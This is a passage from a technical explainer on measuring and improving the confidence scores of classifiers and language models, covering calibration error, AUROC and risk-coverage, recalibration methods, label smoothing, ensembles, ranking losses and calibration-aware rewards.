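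Such a search can have a high discovery ratio even when C is calibrated. Suppose C's answers at 0.9 are again a mixture of answers with a 99% chance of being right and answers with a 60% chance. A search that finds the group with a 60% chance will have a discovery ratio of about 4. It has found a kind of case where C is overconfident, which is useful, but only a random sample of the answers at 0.9 can show whether that score is too high in general.

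*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025) uses estimated calibration error to choose which cases a person should label. The method estimates this error for each unlabelled case by finding labelled cases with similar class probabilities and comparing those probabilities with the labels. It selects the cases with the largest estimated error first and, when errors are equal, the cases where the classifier is least confident.

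The method can therefore select confident answers, but it can't distinguish a confident error from a correct answer with the same probabilities. The labelled cases are also the classifier's training data, and a network is usually more accurate on its training data than on new cases, so the method may miss some overconfidence. Still, it had lower calibration error than the standard methods at nearly every stage of the tests. It also did better than holding out 20% of the labels for recalibration, which greatly reduced accuracy.

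### Uncertainty sampling against random choice

Since random choice needs no confidence scores at all, uncertainty sampling is worth the trouble only if it does better. Bui and colleagues give the accuracy of image classifiers after the last round of queries, averaged over ten runs:

| Dataset | Random | Least confident | Bui and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 93.2% | 95.5% | 95.9% |
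| House numbers (SVHN) | 87.6% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 77.9% | 79.6% | 81.9% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 63.8% | 66.1% | 67.0% |

Choosing the cases the classifier was least confident about gained about two percentage points over choosing at random. After a quarter of the rounds, the gain was still less than one point on every dataset. A classifier trained on few labels may not yet have confidence scores reliable enough to guide the choice.

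Other studies disagree about whether there is any gain. Gonsior and colleagues review three surveys that found uncertainty-based methods best, though each recommended a different method. In other surveys they review, no method beat random choice on every dataset. They suspect the results depend on choices such as the dataset, the type of classifier and the number of labels per round, which most studies vary too little.

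Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many ways of measuring uncertainty. On two tabular datasets, most did no better than an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples, and none beat the same network with margin sampling, which needs only the class probabilities. On CIFAR-10, ensembles of several networks did best, but mainly because they were more accurate to begin with. Even with randomly chosen examples, they matched a single network with margin sampling.

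The gain can be much larger on other kinds of task. *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026) reports that uncertainty sampling needed 935 labelled examples on average to match the accuracy that random choice reached with 2,500. That network predicted numerical values instead of classes, so the result is weak evidence about classifiers. For classifiers, the recent comparisons support trying margin sampling first and labelling a random batch of the same size to check whether margin sampling helps.

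## Changing a bad profile

The remedy depends on whether a classifier's confidence scores are on the wrong scale or rank its answers poorly. Classifier E, with an ECE of 0.18 but an AUROC of 0.734, only needs its scores rescaled. Classifiers A and B, each with an AUROC of 0.516, need a different score, different training or a different model.

### Fitting a new scale

Recalibration adds a function that converts a classifier's scores to better probabilities, and leaves the classifier itself unchanged. Engineers fit this function to labelled cases that they didn't use to train the classifier.

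Platt scaling, the method used with the support vector machines above, fits an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)).

Here s is the classifier's score, p is the new probability, a sets how steep the curve is and b shifts it sideways. Engineers choose a and b to minimise the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(q), where q is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. For a single prediction, −log(q) is 0.11 when q is 0.9 and 4.6 when q is 0.01, so this measure penalises confident errors heavily.

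For E, we can use the log-odds of the confidence, log(c / (1 − c)), as the score. The score is 4.60 at a confidence of 0.99 and 2.94 at 0.95. With a = 1.33 and b = −3.92, the curve maps these scores to 0.9 and 0.5, which are E's accuracies at those two confidence levels.

Isotonic regression can fit any curve in which a higher score never gets a lower probability. Among those curves, it chooses the one that minimises the average of (p − correctness)². It starts with the accuracy at each score. Wherever accuracy falls from one score to the next, it merges the two groups and gives both their pooled accuracy, and it repeats this until accuracy never falls. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers at each of the scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and 55%, 75% and 65% of them are right. The new probabilities are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.70.

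This flexibility takes more data, because each step of the function is a separate estimate. If a step is based on 100 answers and 80% of them are correct, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is roughly 72% to 88%.

Temperature scaling is the usual choice for neural networks. It divides all the class scores z by one number T, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

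pⱼ = e^(zⱼ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_k/T)).

A temperature T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. Neither changes the chosen class, so accuracy stays the same. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* finds T by trying a grid of values and keeping the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood. It notes that fitting a single parameter takes few labelled cases.

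Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it can't correct every pattern of miscalibration. Suppose E always gives its remaining probability to one other class, which is the true class whenever E is wrong. The best temperature is then about 2.69, which changes 0.99 to 0.85 and 0.95 to 0.75. This lowers the ECE from 0.18 to 0.10, whereas Platt scaling lowers it to zero.

A single temperature may also suit some kinds of case poorly. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model* therefore fits a separate temperature for each group of decisions. In one group, the program divided its scores by 0.50, which made them more extreme, but the best value was 2.10. In another, it divided them by 1.76, which was too high.

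The corrections can be large. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models on deciding whether content breaks safety rules, and the best temperatures for the general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. In a two-class decision, a temperature of 9 lowers a confidence of 0.9999 to 0.74.

### What a new scale can't change

A strictly increasing recalibration function g keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. AUROC and the risk-coverage curve depend only on that order, so neither changes. A threshold of t on the old scores selects the same cases as a threshold of g(t) on the new ones.

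Recalibration can turn E into C, but it can't make A or B introspective. Replacing each score with the accuracy at that score gives A and B an ECE of zero but leaves their AUROC at 0.516. Both then have a confidence on errors (o) of about 0.80 and a doubt on correct answers (u) of about 0.20, as D does.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports the same limit for networks that classify every pixel of an image. The fitted temperatures were 1.19 and 1.35, so the networks were only mildly overconfident. Temperature scaling barely changed their calibration error, and it left deferral unchanged or made it worse.

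Isotonic regression can merge different scores, so it isn't always strictly increasing. In the example above, it gives the answers at 0.7 and 0.8 the same new probability, so a user can no longer rank one group above the other. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, nevertheless count it among the methods that keep the order. Histogram binning loses more of the order because it gives every score in a wide band the same value. For deferral, Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning and against vector and Dirichlet scaling, which adjust the classes separately. They cite results by Le Coz and colleagues (2024) in which all of these methods consistently lowered AUROC.

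The rule also applies only when a single function converts the confidence scores of all cases. Separate temperatures for separate groups can change the order of cases from different groups. Platt scaling on the score for one of two classes can change some answers as well as the order of their confidence, because the shift b can move the point at which the answer changes from one class to the other.

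### How temperature can reorder cases

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order of cases even though everyone's scores are divided by the same number. The reason is that the new confidence depends on all the class probabilities, not just the highest. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes:

| | Probabilities at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
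|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second case | 0.512, 0.463, 0.025 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Dividing the class scores by 3 has the same effect as taking the cube root of each probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the first case, the cube roots are 0.832, 0.596 and 0.596, so the confidence is 0.832 / 2.024 ≈ 0.411. In the second, they are 0.800, 0.774 and 0.294, so the confidence is 0.800 / 1.868 ≈ 0.428.

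In the first case, both rivals start well below the top class and gain on it. In the second, one rival was already almost level with the top class, and the other is still small after the change. With two classes there is only one rival, so the order can't change.

Either raising or lowering the temperature can change how images rank by confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images start with confidences of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.38. At a temperature of 0.3, the second image has higher confidence than the first, and at 3.0, the third has higher confidence than the second.

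Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to matter little, because two cases change places only if their confidence curves cross at some temperature. When they trained three types of network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved ECE but hardly changed how well deferral worked. Their general argument is less convincing than this result, because the fitted temperature doesn't have to be close to the crossing point for two cases to swap. They stay swapped at any temperature past that point unless their curves cross again. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the effect can be large, as results below show.

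### Calibration methods that worsen the ranking

Some methods improve calibration during training instead of afterwards, but they can seriously disrupt the order of the scores. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, with and without five such methods. These included mixup, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels; focal loss, which gives less weight to cases the network already classifies confidently; and label smoothing, which replaces the certain labels used in training with slightly uncertain ones.

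These are results for one network, ResNet110, on CIFAR-10:

| Training | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.0099 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.0107 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.0151 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.0245 |

Mixup lowered this network's ECE from 0.041 to 0.030, and focal loss lowered it to 0.016. Neither improved the AUROC, and label smoothing more than doubled the AURC. Temperature scaling made failure detection slightly worse when the temperature was fitted to separate data, and even the best temperature for the test data brought a negligible improvement.

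The formula for the confidence gap, error rate × o − accuracy × u, shows how this can happen. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, with o = 0.80 and u = 0.03. Its gap is 0.080 − 0.027 = 0.053. Training could close the gap by lowering o to 0.27, which would make errors much less confident, or by raising u to about 0.09, which takes only a small loss of confidence on each correct answer. Zhu and colleagues found that mixup and label smoothing reduced the confidence of correct answers, which made calibration worse for those answers even as the overall ECE improved.

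On CIFAR-100, though, mixup lowered the AURC (lower is better) of three of the four networks, at least partly by making them more accurate. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that calibration can help detect failures in certain tasks if done properly. Zhu and colleagues themselves say that improving ECE doesn't necessarily worsen failure detection.

Methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs can cause the same problem. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* reports that several of them, including ODIN and energy scores, were generally worse than the highest class probability at separating correct answers from errors on familiar classes. So anyone who changes a classifier to better handle unseen objects also needs to retest it on familiar ones.

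### Why label smoothing does this

Engineers often use label smoothing because it can improve accuracy. It takes a share α of each label's probability and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class gets a target of 0.91 instead of 1, and every other class gets 0.01 instead of 0.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks from scratch and varied only the smoothing strength α. They used two kinds of network on ImageNet and another to label the pixels of street scenes. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate at high coverage, but the smoothed networks soon did worse than ordinary ones as coverage fell. To keep the error rate at 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed networks had to reject almost every image.

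The effect was stronger on images the network had learned less well. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and looked at the 10% of answers with the highest confidence:

| α | Errors on photographs | Errors on sketches | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 10.0% |

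This seems odd at first, because smoothing lowers the target for every true class by the same amount. Xia and colleagues explain it through the way training adjusts the score of the class the network currently picks. Training raises or lowers each class's score according to the difference between that class's target and its current probability.

With ten classes and α = 0.1, smoothing lowers the target for the right class by 0.09 and raises the target for each wrong class by 0.01. Compared with ordinary training, this pushes the network's top score down harder when it has picked the right class and slightly less when it has picked a wrong one. The top scores of correct answers therefore shrink more than those of errors, and the two groups become harder to tell apart. The difference in treatment is proportional to α, which fits the growing error rates in the table.

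As expected, among test answers with the same confidence, the smoothed ResNet-50 had higher top scores on its errors than on its correct answers, while the ordinary one showed little difference. A smoothed network's scores therefore still contain information about its errors that its probabilities leave out.

### Repairing the score after training

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, looked for a better confidence score that needs no retraining. They tested 84 ready-made ImageNet classifiers, tuning each score on 5,000 labelled images and evaluating it on 45,000 others, over ten random splits.

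To compare classifiers with different accuracies, they rescaled AURC so that 0 is the ideal order and 1 is a random one:

normalised AURC = (AURC − ideal AURC) / (error rate − ideal AURC).

For C this is (0.114 − 0.021) / (0.200 − 0.021) ≈ 0.52. The two networks below show how much the results varied:

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
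| Same, with T fitted by likelihood | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| Same, with T fitted by AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Normalised class score | 0.169 | 0.202 |

For EfficientNet, choosing the temperature to minimise AURC instead of the negative log-likelihood removed more than half of the excess error. AURC can improve here only if cases are reordered, so temperature scaling can matter much more than Rabanser and Papernot's argument implies.

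The best score for EfficientNet doesn't use softmax at all. If m is the average of the class scores, the confidence is

largest of (zⱼ − m) / (|z₁ − m|^p + … + |z_k − m|^p)^(1/p),

and the labelled images serve to choose the power p. On ImageNet, fewer than 500 images were enough for nearly the best result. Before the change, EfficientNet couldn't reach a 2% error rate at any coverage. Afterwards, it reached 2% while answering 55.3% of the cases.

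The new score made VGG16 worse, so Cattelan and Silva recommend keeping the highest probability as the score whenever the new one brings no gain on the labelled images. They found a substantial gain for 58 of the 84 classifiers. After these changes, ranking the classifiers by AURC gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

Cattelan and Silva found that networks with very high probabilities tended to rank their answers well, while the ones that were easy to improve had more moderate probabilities, although they had expected overconfidence to be the main cause of poor rankings. They suspected that label smoothing and mixup were responsible, and later experiments by Xia and colleagues support this for label smoothing. In those experiments, normalising the scores largely repaired the rankings of networks trained with label smoothing and had little effect on those trained without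 it.

Normalising can help because it separates answers that softmax scores equally. For example, class scores of 6 and 4 give the same softmax confidence as scores of 3 and 1. With p = 2 and without subtracting the average, the normalised top score is 6 / √52 ≈ 0.83 for the first pair and 3 / √10 ≈ 0.95 for the second. The answer with the higher raw scores now has lower confidence, and in a smoothed network it is more likely to be wrong. With only two classes, subtracting the average would cancel this difference, but it had little effect in Xia and colleagues' networks, where the average was close to zero.

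Normalising the score also helped on shifted data. A ResNet-50 was 80.8% accurate on ImageNet but 69.8% accurate on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2. By deferring some cases, it could return to 80.8% accuracy while answering 76.2% of the new photographs with the original confidence, or 78.7% with the normalised score. The gain was modest but required no labels for the new photographs.

A normalised score isn't a probability, so anyone who wants to use it with the cost rule still has to recalibrate it. Recalibration has to come after normalisation because it must be fitted to the final score. Cattelan and Silva also tried putting the normalised scores through softmax. This ranked answers almost as well, but it didn't improve calibration much and sometimes harmed it.

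### Averaging several models

When no function of one model's scores separates its errors well, the information has to come from elsewhere, such as disagreement between models. Suppose five networks classify two images. All five give the first image a probability of 0.9 for "cat". Three give the second image 0.9 for "cat", and the other two give it 0.1. Each of those three networks is equally confident about both images, but the averages across all five are 0.90 and 0.58.

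To build a deep ensemble, engineers train the same kind of network several times from different random starting points and average the probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot compared ensembles of five networks with temperature scaling and with self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain cases during training. On CIFAR-100, the ensembles improved the ordering of answers by confidence the most for all three types of network, while self-adaptive training improved it slightly.

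Bayesian averaging, as in the Gaussian processes above, is an alternative. Both methods tend to make a classifier less confident far from the training data, but they can also make it too unsure of its correct answers, so it's worth rechecking calibration afterwards.

The main drawback of an ensemble of five is that it takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Rabanser proposes a way to get disagreement without extra training runs: save copies of a single network at different stages of its training and compare their predictions. The copies still have to be stored and run.

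It's less clear that ensembles are especially good at estimating uncertainty. Cattelan and Silva cite evidence that they may simply be better classifiers, and a more accurate classifier usually has a lower AURC. A fair test would compare an ensemble with a single larger network that is equally accurate and takes about as much compute to run.

### Training for a better order

A ranking loss adds a penalty to training whenever two answers are in the wrong order. For one correct answer and one wrong one, a simple version is

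penalty = max(0, m − (confidence of correct − confidence of wrong)),

where m is the margin the engineer wants between them. With m = 0.2, a correct answer at 0.9 and an error at 0.5 cause no penalty, but a correct answer at 0.7 and an error at 0.8 cause a penalty of 0.3. Shifting all the confidence scores up or down by the same amount doesn't change the penalty, so a network can't reduce it just by being less confident in everything.

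Modern networks classify nearly all their training cases correctly by the end of training, which leaves few errors to compare. The correctness ranking loss (Moon and colleagues, 2020) gets around this problem by recording how often the network has classified each training case correctly so far. It then pushes the network to be more confident about the cases it has classified correctly more often.

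Zhu and colleagues compared it with two methods that look for a flat minimum, a set of network weights that can change slightly without raising the training loss much. One method averages the weights from many points in the training run. The other, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains the network to do well even after the most harmful small change to its weights. They reasoned that if small changes don't overturn a correct answer, its class must score well above the others, so its confidence should stand out from that of the errors.

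These are the results for ResNet110:

| Training | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.908 | 0.041 | 0.850 | 0.157 |
| Correctness ranking loss | 0.929 | 0.017 | 0.863 | 0.110 |
| Both flat-minimum methods | 0.938 | 0.005 | 0.872 | 0.034 |

Both approaches improved calibration and ranking together, so the two aims conflict only under particular methods. The flat-minimum methods also raised ResNet110's AUROC on damaged CIFAR-10 images from 0.795 to 0.847.

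In the last stages of ordinary training, accuracy on test images kept rising while the AUROC fell. Stopping early would have preserved the higher AUROC but left accuracy considerably lower. With flat minima, the AUROC kept improving until the end of training.

### A separate model that predicts errors

Another option is to leave the classifier unchanged and train a second model to predict whether each of its answers is right. This model can use the classifier's internal features, which contain more information about a case than the final class probabilities. ConfidNet, published by Corbière and colleagues in 2019, is a well-known example.

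ConfidNet learns from the classifier's errors on its training data, but Zhu and colleagues point out that there may be very few. A network that gets 99.9% of 50,000 training images right makes only 50 errors, and these may differ from its errors on new images. Training ConfidNet on separate labelled data avoids both problems, but the classifier then can't be trained on that data.

A second model can also test how well the classifier's confidence scores rank its answers. Rabanser and Papernot argue that if the second model can't find errors any better than those scores do, the ranking is probably already close to the best available. If it does much better, the scores are missing something the network's features contain. The first result depends on how good the second model is, because a weak one may miss a pattern that a stronger one would find.

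Extra outputs for confidence don't always help. Cattelan and Silva report a finding by Leo Feng and colleagues (2023) about some of the best methods that train a classifier and its deferral rule together. After training, the classifier's ordinary highest probability gave better results than the special confidence output. The highest probability from the same network is therefore a useful baseline for any separately trained failure predictor.

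### Confidence Boosting

Triebel and colleagues tried in 2013 to build introspection directly into a boosting classifier. Their starting point was AdaBoost, a standard boosting method. For its simple rules they used decision stumps, which compare one feature of a case with a threshold and answer accordingly. Standard AdaBoost works as follows:

1. Give all n training cases a weight of 1/n.
2. Find the best threshold for each feature, and pick the stump with the smallest weighted error, ε.
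3. Calculate the stump's vote, ln((1 − ε) / ε).
4. Multiply the weight of every case the stump got wrong by e to the power of its vote.
5. Repeat from step 2, then classify new cases by the weighted vote of all the stumps.

If a stump has an error of 0.2, its vote has a weight of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and the cases it got wrong count four times as much in the next round.

Confidence Boosting changes only step 2, where it picks the stump with the highest point-biserial or simplified correlation. A stump gives only a yes or a no, so the researchers used a cumulative normal curve to convert a case's distance from the threshold to a probability, and then calculated the entropy. They hoped that combining introspective stumps would give an introspective classifier, but they had no proof, and a weighted vote needn't have the same correlations as the stumps it combines.

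The researchers trained AdaBoost and Confidence Boosting on the same two road signs as before and showed both classifiers the unseen roadworks sign. The histogram for Confidence Boosting was further towards high entropy. But AdaBoost was also fairly uncertain about the unseen sign, so the test doesn't show that Confidence Boosting corrects severe overconfidence. They also didn't show how uncertain either classifier was about familiar signs, so Confidence Boosting may have been more uncertain about those too.

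The method loses some accuracy because it no longer picks the stump with the smallest error. This is probably why it got one image of the familiar signs wrong. Triebel and colleagues expected the training error to fall more slowly and suggested using more stumps to compensate. They also considered picking stumps by a weighted sum of accuracy and introspection, but decided against it to avoid having another setting to tune.

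The results are too limited to recommend the method today. Later tests of ranking losses give stronger support to its central idea, which is to reward a good relation between confidence and correctness during training.

### From symptom to remedy

The table starts from measurements on labelled test data. Checking a remedy requires data that was not used to fit it, and a comparison of accuracy as well, because a change that improves the confidence scores may reduce accuracy.

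| Symptom | Remedy to try | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| High ECE, good AUROC (E) | Temperature scaling with few labels, Platt scaling if one parameter fits badly, isotonic regression with many labels | ECE falls and AUROC stays about the same |
| Good ECE overall, poor ECE in one type of case | A separate temperature for each type | ECE falls within each type, and the order between types doesn't get worse |
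| Poor AUROC after training with label smoothing or mixup | Normalised class scores, or a temperature fitted by AURC; retrain without smoothing if possible | Selective risk falls at the coverage you need |
| Poor AUROC, confident errors (A) | An ensemble, a flat-minimum method or a ranking loss | o falls by more than u rises |
| Poor AUROC, doubt everywhere (B) | Normalised class scores first, then the remedies for A | u falls by more than o rises |
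| ECE near zero, AUROC near 0.5 (D) | A different model or more informative inputs, since recalibration can't help | AUROC rises clearly above 0.5 |
| A separate failure predictor finds many more errors than the confidence score | Use its output as the confidence, then recalibrate it | AUROC rises on new data, not only on the data used to train the predictor |
| Confident answers on unseen classes | An ensemble or Bayesian averaging | AUROC between familiar cases and classes left out of training rises, and AUROC on familiar errors doesn't fall |

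## Applying the same checks to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On a multiple-choice question it works like any other classifier, because it gives each of the letters A to D a probability, and the highest probability can serve as its confidence. Open questions have no fixed list of classes, so researchers have to choose how to obtain a confidence score and how to decide whether an answer is correct. Both choices can change the error profile they measure, even when the answers stay the same.

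### Ways to obtain a confidence score

The confidence score that takes the least compute is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. On open questions, this probability depends on the answer's wording as well as its content. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Canberra" 0.45. It looks unsure by this score, although 95% of its probability is on the right city.

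You can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number along with its answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that four models mostly stated confidences above 85%, in steps of five points, which leaves few distinct values for ranking the answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained to state its confidence gave different numbers for answers with the same meaning.

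In self-evaluation, the model is asked whether its own answer is true, and the probability it assigns to "True" is its confidence. *InternalInspector I²* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison in which this method did badly with a small model, LLaMA-2-7B. On trivia questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.47 for self-evaluation, 0.20 for the answer's probability and 0.16 for a classifier that used the model's internal state.

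Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. Yu and colleagues do this with semantic entropy. A second model groups the answers by meaning, and they calculate the entropy from each group's share of the answers. The confidence is e^(−entropy), so it is 0.5 if 16 answers split evenly between two meanings and about 0.06 if all 16 differ in meaning.

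Measuring confidence by how often a model's answers agree detects only some errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, so agreement would give a low confidence. When they asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, though there is only one. One of those two wrong answers must have appeared in at least half the trials, so the confidence would be at least 0.5.

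Bottman and colleagues found a similar limit when they compared twelve models. Models whose ten answers agreed more were more accurate on two sets of questions (correlations of 0.93 and 0.87), but the link was weak on two others (0.43 and 0.46). As an extra signal, they compared a direct answer with one reached in steps. For example, you ask who was First Lady when the Second World War ended, then who was President at that time and who his wife was. If the two final answers differ, at least one is wrong.

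Researchers with access to a model's internal states can also train a small predictor of its errors. Each layer of a model adds an update to a running list of numbers. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on features of these updates, such as whether each one points in the same direction as the final result. On nine models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, the predictor had a lower area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) than the highest probability in 41 of 45 comparisons.

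The gain varied widely. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the predictor lowered a small Llama model's AURC from 0.505 to 0.287, but a Qwen model's only from 0.111 to 0.109. The predictor also needed thousands of labelled questions from the same set it was tested on, so the gain may be smaller on new kinds of question.

### One set of answers, five results

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Binary Rewards* how much the source of the score matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions.

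The trained model answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly. The researchers then obtained confidence scores for it in five ways:

| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the model | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Simple predictor using the internal state | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Second language model, trained with log loss | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
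| Second language model, trained with Brier score | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 |

The stated confidences don't help find the errors. A model that states 100% for every answer would produce the same first row, since its ECE and Brier score would both equal its error rate of 0.37.

The probability of the answer's tokens is almost as badly calibrated, because the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning and then writes it with near certainty. Damani and colleagues therefore say this score performs poorly. But it has the highest AUROC in the table, so it resembles classifier E and might be the most useful of the five after recalibration. The simple predictor is closer to D because it has tolerable calibration but hardly any discrimination.

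### Deciding which answers are correct

You also need to mark each answer right or wrong to draw an error profile. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, a strict rule that may reject a right answer for its wording. Yu and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and a lenient judge may accept a wrong answer.

Suppose a strict grading rule wrongly rejects one in ten of C's right answers at both confidence levels. C would then look overconfident, even though its answers and confidence are unchanged. Its measured accuracy would fall from 80% to 72%, its ECE would rise from 0 to 0.08, and its AUROC would fall from 0.734 to 0.667.

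Scores based on agreement also require judging whether two answers mean the same thing. Yu and colleagues replaced the language model that made this judgement with a count of shared words. AUROC fell by at most 0.019 with HotpotQA's short answers, but by 0.149 for one model and 0.131 for another when the answers were full sentences. The larger drops probably occurred because the word count put paraphrases of the same answer in different groups.

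Studies treat refusals differently. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a separate model to sort replies into answers, abstentions and claims that the question is unanswerable. Yu and colleagues instead count every refusal as wrong. One training method they tested, Rewarding Doubt, caused a Mistral model to decline 34.5% of the HotpotQA questions. With those refusals counted as wrong, its reported accuracy was 24.6%, but it was right on about 38% of the questions it answered.

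Counting refusals as errors can also make a profile look better. If the model gives its refusals low confidence, they count as doubtful errors and raise the AUROC. This may partly explain why that Mistral model had an AUROC of 0.907, the highest of the five methods on those questions.

### Reasoning models that check their own reasoning

Mei and colleagues studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, all released between December 2024 and February 2025. The questions came from five collections. All four models scored above 90% on two of them, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. The other three were StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated steps of reasoning; GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions; and SimpleQA, which has questions with short factual answers.

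The models were generally overconfident on the last three collections, and none of them got more than 40% of SimpleQA right. Across the five collections, Gemini's ECE had a correlation of −1 with its accuracy, as you would expect if its average confidence stayed the same however hard the questions were. Claude was the best calibrated overall, and its correlation was weaker, at −0.69.

More reasoning didn't reliably improve calibration. The researchers could vary the length of reasoning only for Claude and o3-mini. From the shortest to the longest setting, average accuracy on GPQA rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly, but ECE rose more.

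They also looked separately at questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning length. On those, longer reasoning raised ECE by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on such questions is zero, so the ECE there is the average confidence on errors, o. o3-mini therefore became noticeably more confident on questions it never got right, but these figures don't measure how its confidence in correct answers changed.

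In a second experiment, a fresh copy of each model received the reasoning and the answer from the first attempt. It had to give a new confidence in that answer, but it wasn't asked to change the answer. The researchers compared three prompts on the three harder collections, without Gemini:

| Prompt | Task | First confidence shown? | Change in average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Think about the reasoning | Yes | Fell on GPQA and StrategyQA, rose on SimpleQA, slightly higher overall |
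| Medium | Identify the flaws in the reasoning | Yes | Fell on all three |
| High | Identify the flaws in the reasoning | No | Fell on GPQA and SimpleQA, rose on StrategyQA |

The models behind these averages differed. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA with the two prompts that asked for flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, most clearly on StrategyQA and SimpleQA, and the share of its answers with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95 nearly doubled. Mei and colleagues suggest that details of Claude's design, which is not public, may be responsible.

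For example, o3-mini and Claude both got one GPQA chemistry question wrong, with first confidences of 95% and 90%. After the low, medium and high prompts, o3-mini gave 95%, 75% and 80%, while Claude gave 95% each time and found no significant flaws in the reasoning.

Mei and colleagues call their method "introspective uncertainty quantification". Here "introspective" means that the model examines its earlier reasoning, not that it has an introspective error profile. The procedure could improve calibration without making the profile introspective. Suppose a model is right 35% of the time and states 90% confidence in every answer. If asking it to find flaws lowers every score to 70%, its ECE falls from 0.55 to 0.35, but its AUROC stays at 0.5.

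Prompting a model to look for flaws implies that there are some, so it may lower confidence in right answers too. The rise in ECE on StrategyQA with the high prompt fits this, because many answers there were already right. You would need AUROC or separate histograms for right and wrong answers to tell whether confidence dropped mainly for wrong answers, but the study reports calibration measures instead.

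### Rewards for well-placed confidence

A reward that counts only right answers gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)².

If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence q, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

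The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right, and the reward is then p². For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average, while stating 100% earns −0.4. Because p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some measures that reward honest probabilities lack this second property. If log loss replaced the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being correct would score about −0.31 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero would score 0, so the model would score higher by giving the wrong answer.

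On the HotpotQA questions, the new reward lowered the ECE of the stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. But the ordinary model's token probabilities already had an AUROC of 0.72, so on these questions the new reward mainly improved the calibration of the stated confidence.

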